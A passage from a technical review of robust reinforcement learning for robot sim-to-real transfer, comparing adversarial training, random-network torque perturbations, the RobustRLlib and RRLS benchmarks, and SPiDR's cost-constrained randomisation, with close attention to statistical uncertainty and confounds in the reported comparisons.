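| Randomisation and adversary | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Randomisation and adaptation | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The first two rows give an unusually direct comparison of randomisation with and without an adversary. Adding the adversary lowered the return by 0.06 in familiar conditions, made no difference after moderate changes and raised it by 0.16 after large ones. GRAM kept nearly all of this gain and lost almost nothing in familiar conditions.

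The variance-based switch contributed little to GRAM's success. Without it, the policy scored 0.93, 0.80 and 0.55. Keeping the adaptive and adversarial training data separate hurt performance more, lowering the score after large changes to 0.46. The adversary was also unnecessary when the designer could anticipate the change. When the researchers widened the range of extra mass to 9 kg, the adaptive policy trained without an adversary outperformed the others with a 9 kg load.

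Queeney and colleagues tested three methods on the real robot in seven scenarios, running five trials per method in each scenario, or 105 in total. The robot reached a goal 6 metres away in every trial of the four easier scenarios. GRAM took 8.2 seconds on average, compared with 8.7 for the policy trained with an adversary and 9.4 for the adaptive policy.

| Scenario | GRAM | Randomisation and adversary | Randomisation and adaptation |
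|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg load | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery surface | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The two methods with an adversary clearly did better than the one without. GRAM's lead of 15 successes to 12 is much less certain. If both methods were equally likely to succeed, all three failures in the 30 trials would fall to the same method about 22% of the time. The hardware trials did not include plain domain randomisation, so the large benefit of adding an adversary to it has been shown only in simulation.

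### Random networks in place of random parameters

Disturbances can also replace most of the randomisation. *Crossing The Gap* (2020) describes random force injection, which keeps the simulator's parameters fixed and adds random forces at every time step. This leaves fewer ranges to tune, but the forces largely cancel out over time. If a joint receives a random torque between −50 and 50 newton metres (Nm) at each step, the average over 100 steps is typically only about 3 Nm from zero. *HiLo* (2025) uses an extended version that adds a constant torque offset in some episodes, together with a delay in the robot's actions.

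Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, make the extra torque depend on the robot's state. They start from the observation that changing a simulator parameter is equivalent to adding a torque. For a single joint with inertia $M$, angle $q$ and motor torque $\tau$, the motion follows $M\ddot q=\tau$. If the inertia is larger by $m$, then

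$$(M+m)\ddot q=\tau\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad M\ddot q=\tau-m\ddot q.$$

The heavier joint therefore moves like the original one with an extra torque of $-m\ddot q$. Randomising inertia can only produce torques of this form, and cannot imitate, for example, a springy joint whose torque depends on its angle. A neural network can represent many more relationships:

$$\tau_{\text{extra}}=\tau_{\max}\tanh\big(\text{network}_\phi(s)\big).$$

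At the start of each episode, the program draws the network's weights $\phi$ at random and keeps them fixed for that episode. The network applies torques of up to 50 Nm to the joints and forces of up to 80 N to the body, but only in half of the simulated robots. It isn't trained to cause falls, so it isn't an adversary.

The method was tested on TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. The tests compared it with extended random force injection and with domain randomisation, which was tried with three sets of ranges.

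| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and link mass, multiple of normal | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Torque constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0–5 ms | 0–10 ms | 0–15 ms |
| Forward-speed error | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

The baseline used the reference ranges because these gave the lowest error in nominal conditions. All methods had 10,000 policy updates with the same number of samples per update, so the baseline was trained as much as the others. It also had some tuning, but for accurate walking rather than robustness to unfamiliar conditions.

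The next table gives simulation results. The commanded speed was 0.8 m/s in the first three rows. In the last two it was 0.4 m/s, and each success rate comes from 2,048 simulated robots.

| Test | Domain randomisation | Random force injection | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, normal joints | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Speed, highest damping and friction in the joints | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
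| Speed, springy joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Success within the baseline's training ranges | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Success with ranges about 10% wider | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |

Random networks did best throughout, even within the ranges on which the randomisation baseline had trained. With normal joints, the baseline averaged 0.42 m/s, which is 0.38 m/s below the commanded speed, so its root-mean-square error should be at least 0.38 m/s. However, the same paper reports an error of 0.20 m/s for a nominal test at the same maximum speed. These numbers are inconsistent unless the two tests used different speed profiles.

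Cha and colleagues then transferred three separately trained policies per method to the real robot. On the laboratory floor, all methods followed speed commands about equally well. The researchers then added 3 kg to each foot, mounted extra batteries and had the robot cross a soft gym mat. All three policies trained with domain randomisation fell, those trained with random force injection had mixed results, and all three trained with random networks crossed the mat. If domain randomisation and random networks were equally effective, the chance that the three successes among their six policies would all come from random networks would be 1 in 20. The result is encouraging but rests on very few policies.

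These experiments compare random networks with domain randomisation as alternatives. They do not test whether using both would work better, or whether having an adversary choose the networks' weights would improve the results.

*ADAPT* (2026) instead estimates the disturbance and gives the estimate to the policy. It trained a humanoid with forces of up to 40 N on the torso. In simulated tests with forces of up to 60 N, the humanoid followed commands better than the baseline. The researchers also tested the real robot by pushing its torso by hand and hanging weights of 1 to 4 kg from one of its hands.

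### What hardware trials can show

Trials on physical robots include effects that a simulator may omit or simplify, such as compliant ground, imperfect motors and errors in the robot's estimate of its own posture. They can therefore show whether a weakness found in simulation also exists on the physical robot, as the 3° attack on ANYmal did, and whether a policy copes with errors that nobody thought to randomise.

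Tests on real robots are less suited than simulation to finding a policy's worst case, because engineers cannot apply a precisely timed force at every control step and often stop a trial before the robot damages itself. Pushes by hand also vary, and an operator who knows which policy is running may unintentionally push differently.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) shows one way to make small trials fairer. The researchers compared policies trained without randomisation, with randomised friction and with randomised slopes, running ten trials of each. They alternated the policies at random so that gradual changes, such as a draining battery or worn feet, would affect all three similarly. The policy trained without randomisation did well in one test but fell in nine of ten trials on an incline. The policy trained with randomised friction fell in some trials, and the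 one trained with randomised slopes could cross the uneven terrain.

Small numbers of trials still leave wide uncertainty about success rates. A robot that succeeds in five of five trials could have a true success rate as low as 55%, and one that succeeds in 15 of 15 could have a rate as low as about 82%. Reliably distinguishing a success rate of 90% from one of 95% would take more than 400 trials per policy. Repeated trials of a single policy are also weak evidence about the next training run, which may produce a better or worse policy. Of the 185 robot learning papers whose main transfer claim He and Xu graded, 78% isolated the effect of what they transferred, but only 8% also reported how much the results varied. The survey identified no independent replication.

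## Benchmark comparisons of single and combined methods

Most experiments so far compare one new method with a few baselines, on tests chosen by its developers. A benchmark runs many methods on the same tests. RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, includes 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones. The six earlier benchmarks and libraries they compare it with each evaluate at most four robust methods. The robust methods in RobustRLlib score higher on average than the standard ones, but part of the difference comes from their base algorithms. The benchmark also lacks some of the versions needed to tell whether two techniques work better together than alone.

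### How RobustRLlib scores its methods

The benchmark has 273 perturbation settings. The main 220 change one property at a time, such as gravity, body shape or motor strength, and are used to test 14 of the robust methods and all 6 standard ones. Another 44 are used to compare different kinds of shift, and the last 9 are for tests with several shifts at once. Each method trains with five random seeds, and each trained policy runs for 20 episodes per setting.

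Half of the 220 settings are for online methods, which collect experience by running their policy. The other half are for offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset of about a million recorded transitions. Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Chen and colleagues convert the average return $\bar R$ into a score:

$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}.$$

On Hopper, $R_{\min}$ is −20, the return of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234, the return of an expert policy. A return of 1,607 therefore scores 50. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100.

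A score of 100 doesn't mean the same thing on every task. On CarRacing, it is the return at which the task counts as solved, while on LunarLander it is the nominal return of IQL, a standard offline method. These reference values are the same for all methods, so they cannot change the ranking within a task, but they affect how much each task contributes to the overall average.

### How much the robust methods gain

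Chen and colleagues group the 220 settings into four levels of severity. For gravity on Hopper, the mildest settings are 0.9 and 1.1 times normal and the most severe are 0.6 and 1.4 times. The robust methods' lead over the standard ones falls from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

Both groups' scores also fall, so the narrower lead does not necessarily mean robust methods lose a larger share of their performance. If scores of 40 and 30 fell to 20 and 15, the lead would halve even though both groups lost half their score. All but 8 of the 220 settings change the physics, so the figures provide little evidence about sensor errors or delays.

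The two groups also have different base algorithms, so Chen and colleagues calculate a second gain, which compares each robust method with its own base algorithm where the benchmark includes it. The table gives both gains in points, with 95% intervals for the second.

| Type of robust method | Gain over the six standard methods | Gain over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learner | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
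| Online, changes the training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, changes the learner | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, changes the data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, generates future states | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

The first gain in the last row is misleading because all three methods of this type use IQL, which does much better than the average standard method. About three-quarters of their 9.8-point lead comes from IQL itself, and the interval for the rest includes zero. Online methods gain more over their base algorithms, perhaps because they can collect experience that a fixed dataset does not contain.

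### Which methods lead on which shifts

The 44 settings that test different kinds of shift all use Hopper. Two online methods tie for first place. DR-SAC combines domain randomisation with SAC, so it also maximises entropy. ATLA-SA-PPO trains PPO against an adversary that falsifies observations, and adds memory and a smoothness regulariser.

| Shift | Leading online method | Variation in its training | Examples of tests |
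|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | DR-SAC | Gravity, body shape and motor strength, ±10% | Motors at 80% strength, 60 N pushes |
| Latency | DR-SAC | No delays | Observations up to 16 ms late, commands 8 ms late |
| Observations | ATLA-SA-PPO | Learned errors of up to 0.075 | Random noise, calculated attacks |
| Actions | ATLA-SA-PPO | No altered actions | Random noise, commands with a constant offset |

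Each method thus performs best on one kind of shift that was absent from its training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shift a method was designed for does not reliably predict where it does best. RARL-PPO, for example, trains with external forces but does not perform best on dynamics shifts. Its adversary on Hopper could apply only 5 N to the foot, while the test applies 60 N to the torso.

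The ranking uses absolute scores, so it does not show which part of a method is responsible for its lead. DR-SAC may lead on latency because of randomisation, entropy maximisation or some other feature of SAC. ATLA-SA-PPO's memory may help it handle a constant offset, since a policy can infer the offset from its recent observations. The result for calculated observation attacks is also hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues state that their attack requires a policy without recurrent memory, so it is unclear how they applied it to ATLA-SA-PPO, which has such memory.

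The "DR" in DR-SAC could be mistaken for domain randomisation. In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the name for "distributionally robust soft actor-critic", an offline method that guards against unfavourable dynamics without using randomised simulators.

### Several shifts at once

Real robots often face several shifts at once. Chen and colleagues tested combined shifts on two tasks with ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, the strongest online and offline methods in their benchmark. RORL learns from recorded data and keeps its policy and value estimates smooth around the recorded states.

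The Hopper test simultaneously varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the torso with a force of 119 N, added noise to the torques and delayed commands by one or two steps. In the Pusher test, a robot arm had to move an object to a goal while its mass, damping, motor strength, sensors and control rate varied. The goal was also 25 cm from its usual place.

Both methods fell below half of their nominal score when all the shifts occurred together, a larger drop than any single kind of shift caused. Changed dynamics did the most damage on both tasks. The second most damaging shift was latency on Hopper and the displaced goal on Pusher, where it lowered the score by about a quarter.

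This result could occur even if the shifts do not reinforce each other. Latency alone reduces Hopper's score to less than half its nominal value, and changed dynamics alone reduce it even more. Pusher's ranges are extreme, with link masses from 0.03 to 32 times normal and joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times normal. The test did not include DR-SAC, which performed best under both dynamics and latency shifts. The results show that two strong methods fail under severe combined shifts, but they do not show whether combining techniques would have helped.

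A separate test used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At the most severe levels tested, the model kept 95% of its nominal performance when gravity changed but only 33% when the images were blurred. Randomising masses and friction would not prepare a policy for degraded images.

### Randomisation and entropy in a two-by-two comparison

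Four methods in the library could in principle separate the effects of randomisation and entropy.

| | One simulator | Randomised simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no entropy bonus | PPO | DR-PPO |
| Maximum entropy | SAC | DR-SAC |

If the two techniques reinforce each other, randomisation should help SAC more than it helps PPO. With the methods' names standing for their scores, the difference is

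$$(\text{DR-SAC}-\text{SAC})-(\text{DR-PPO}-\text{PPO}).$$

RobustRLlib does not provide the data needed to calculate this number. Chen and colleagues ran PPO, SAC and DR-SAC on the main tests, but ran DR-PPO only on two harder robot tasks in a different simulator, Isaac Lab, where they ran neither version of SAC. They also plot most individual scores without tabulating them. The closest published figure is the 6.6-point average gain for online methods that change the training environment. That average covers two methods, evidently DR-SAC and RARL-PPO.

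Filling the empty cell would still not isolate entropy, because PPO and SAC differ in much more than their entropy terms. These are their settings for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d:

| | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy coefficient | 0 | Adjusted automatically |
| Training steps | 2 million | 1 million |
| Average number of times each step is used | 10 | About 256 |
| Hidden layers | 2 of 64 units | 2 of 256 units |
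| Training time on Walker2d | 0.8 hours | 1.6 hours |

The most important difference between SAC and PPO is that SAC is off-policy, meaning it reuses experience from earlier policies, while PPO is on-policy and learns only from recent data. In this benchmark, off-policy methods generally score higher on the walking, running and hopping robots, and on-policy methods do better on a maze and on CarRacing. All the off-policy online methods here use SAC, so reusing old data and maximising entropy always occur together.

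Subtracting SAC's score from DR-SAC's removes any advantage that off-policy learning brings equally with and without randomisation, but reusing old data could also make randomisation itself more effective. PPO updates its policy after every batch of 2,048 steps. Once a hopper can stay upright for a full episode of 1,000 steps, each batch contains only two or three episodes, and so two or three versions of the simulator. SAC draws each batch of 256 steps from a memory of up to a million, which can contain hundreds of versions. Randomisation could therefore help SAC more than PPO even if entropy had no effect.

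Hamed and colleagues filled all four cells in their study of randomisation ranges and found no consistent advantage for either algorithm, but their study has the same confound.

### What ATLA-SA adds to ATLA

ATLA and ATLA-SA both use PPO, the same type of adversary and about 5 million training steps. But on most tasks ATLA-SA adds both memory of the last 100 steps and the smoothness regulariser, so we can't tell from a higher score which of them helped. The learning rates also differ. On Hopper, ATLA-SA's learning rate is about three times as high for the policy and 40 times as high for the critic.

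The original ATLA experiments added memory first and then the regulariser. On Hopper, about two-thirds of the combined gain under attack came after adding the regulariser, though the order may affect this share. The experiments tested attacks on observations, so the split may differ for RobustRLlib's other shifts.

Comparing either method with plain PPO has another problem: PPO trained for only 2 million steps, a difference Chen and colleagues kept from the original ATLA experiments. The 5.5-point gain for online methods that change the learner includes both ATLA and ATLA-SA, so some of it may come from training on two and a half times as much experience.

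### Randomisation with a safety limit

A policy can complete its task under changed conditions and still damage the robot. In one of the Isaac Lab tasks, a Franka arm has to pull open a drawer. An attempt succeeds if the drawer opens by more than 30 cm. Movements beyond the joints' limits add to a violation score, which may not exceed 20 per episode. The tests cover 14 conditions outside the training ranges, with 128 episodes in each and three training seeds.

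DR-PPO matched the 99.6% success rate of a method called SPiDR, but none of DR-PPO's episodes stayed within the cost budget, compared with 84% of SPiDR's. DR-PPO's objective does not include this cost. The comparison shows that a high return can hide unsafe behaviour, but not that SPiDR's particular form of caution is necessary, because a cost limit combined with ordinary randomisation might also have helped.

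As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, start from exactly this simpler combination. It maximises the average return over randomised simulators while keeping the average cost below a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}[J(\pi,P_\xi)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}[C(\pi,P_\xi)]\le d.$$

An average can hide dangerous cases. Suppose that a policy has a cost of 10 in nine simulators and 90 in a tenth. The average is 18, which meets a budget of 20, but a real robot that resembles the tenth simulator would far exceed it. The real robot may also differ from all ten. The researchers prove that its cost is at most the average simulated cost plus

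$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[W(P_\xi,P^*)],$$

where $W$ measures how far the simulated next states are from those of the real dynamics $P^*$, and $L$ limits how fast the expected future cost can change with the state. The expectation covers the simulators and the situations that the policy meets in them. With $\gamma=0.9$ the factor in front is $9L$, so small errors in the simulator can matter a great deal.

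Nobody can calculate $W$ without data from the real robot. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement between simulators:

1. Run the policy in a randomised simulator, as usual.
2. At each step, apply the same action from the same state in several other randomised simulators.
3. Calculate the variance of each number in the predicted next state, and add the variances up.
4. Multiply the sum by a weight $\lambda$ and add the result to the cost of that step.
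5. Train the policy with any algorithm that can handle a cost limit.

Chen and colleagues used eight extra simulators and $\lambda=0.075$. If the variances at one step add up to 10, the penalty is 0.75, and 27 such steps use up the budget of 20 even if the robot never exceeds a joint limit. The policy therefore avoids movements whose outcomes depend heavily on unknown friction or mass.

In theory, a policy that meets the stricter limit also meets the original one on the real robot, provided such a policy exists and the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's errors. The penalty can be too small if all the simulators have the same error. For example, if none of them models the delay in a motor, their predictions may agree perfectly and all be wrong. The penalty can also make the policy avoid a rewarding movement that is safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

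The original SPiDR paper compares SPiDR with ordinary domain randomisation, which the drawer test does not. In experiments on two real robots, ordinary randomisation could exceed its cost limit, while SPiDR stayed within the limit and performed as well or better. This supports adding a form of pessimism to randomisation where a mistake would be serious, although SPiDR derives its pessimism from disagreement rather than from training an adversary.

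### Earlier benchmarks

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared fewer methods but gave them all the same base algorithm, TD3. They trained each method for 5 million steps with ten seeds on five simulated robots, then tested it on a grid of values for three physical properties. Scores are scaled so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3, which searches randomised simulators for the worst parameters, gets 1. The table gives the average score over the five robots and the returns for Ant.

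| Method | Worst case, score | Average, score | Ant, worst case | Ant, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −124 | 2,600 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 | −745 | 4,198 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 | 960 | 4,651 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 | 20 | 7,501 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,323 | 5,577 |

Domain randomisation has the best average performance and M2TD3 has the best worst-case performance, as their objectives would suggest. On Ant, the policy trained with domain randomisation gets almost no reward in its worst environment despite its high average. M2TD3 combines varied simulators with worst-case selection and beats plain TD3 on both measures. This is better evidence for combining methods than RobustRLlib provides, because M2TD3 and TD3 share a base algorithm. None of these methods has an entropy term, so the benchmark does not test entropy maximisation.

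One robot, a humanoid that has to stand up, makes the averages over robots less reliable. On this robot, M2TD3's worst-case return is about 7,300 higher than TD3's, but its standard deviation between training runs is about 24,300. Dividing scores by this small and uncertain lead magnifies the differences between the other methods. NR-MDP scores −2.22 on the humanoid, which lowers its average worst-case score from −0.18 to −0.58.

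*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of shifts. It has more than 60 tasks and can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment, either at random or with an adversary, which can be a large language model. On Ant, false observations from the language model lowered PPO's return more than uniform random noise did.

The experiments tested different methods on different tasks. PPO and SAC were tested on HalfCheetah with noise, while ATLA and two other robust methods were tested on opening a door and lifting an object. One of those two, a SAC-based method called RSC, was more robust than ATLA on these tasks. The tests changed pairs of features together, such as the door's distance and the height of its handle. RSC is designed to handle misleading correlations of this kind, while ATLA is designed to handle false observations. The experiments do not compare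 adding a second technique with using one alone.

In their results, PPO's performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the noise appeared only in testing. Scores from tests with noise that was also present in training are therefore not comparable with scores from tests that introduce it afterwards. Schott and colleagues describe both earlier benchmarks as young and less mature than general libraries for robust machine learning.

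### What makes comparisons unfair

Equal training experience is hard to define when a method has a second learner. On RobustRLlib's main tests, ATLA's policy trains for 5 million steps and PPO's for 2 million. On the Isaac Lab tasks, Chen and colleagues instead match the total number of interactions, including those used to train the adversary. ATLA's policy therefore gets half as much experience as DR-PPO's on the Unitree G1 humanoid, where the total is about 147 million steps. SPiDR's eight extra simulations per step do not count towards the total, so it simulates about nine times as many steps as DR-PPO under the same nominal budget.

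The ranking can also depend on whether the training budget is measured in interactions or time. In Hamed and colleagues' experiments, SAC needed fewer interactions than PPO to learn to spin an object with a finger, but PPO often took less time because it used parallel simulators. The length of training matters too. In RRLS, RARL's return on Walker settled only towards the end of the 5 million steps, so a shorter experiment would have ended before RARL had finished learning.

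Tuning effort is rarely equal either. In RobustRLlib's main tests, PPO uses the same learning settings for every task, except for an image network on CarRacing. RARL-PPO uses special schedules for CarRacing and the maze, with a warm-up period and two blocks of policy updates for each block of adversary updates. Tuning can even remove the technique being tested. RAMBO, an offline method that combines SAC with an adversarial dynamics model, uses an adversary weight of zero on Walker2d.

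Domain randomisation has an advantage when its training range matches the test range. In RRLS, domain randomisation and M2TD3 both train on the test ranges, which go up to 75 times the normal mass for one of Ant's legs, while plain TD3 trains only in the nominal environment. RobustRLlib is stricter, because DR-SAC trains on changes of up to 10% and most tests on the walking robots go up to 40%. But DR-SAC still varies the same three properties that these tests change, and a designer may not know in advance which properties will change on a real robot.

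Changing the base algorithm can reverse a result. In the earlier comparison with adversary populations, domain randomisation on PPO did worse on HalfCheetah than training without it. In RRLS, with TD3 and different ranges, domain randomisation had the highest average return on the same robot and a slightly better worst case than M2TD3. Keeping the base algorithm fixed, as in RRLS and the experiments with four versions of MPO, shows more clearly what a technique adds. The result may still not hold for another algorithm, so the comparison needs repeating on at least one more.
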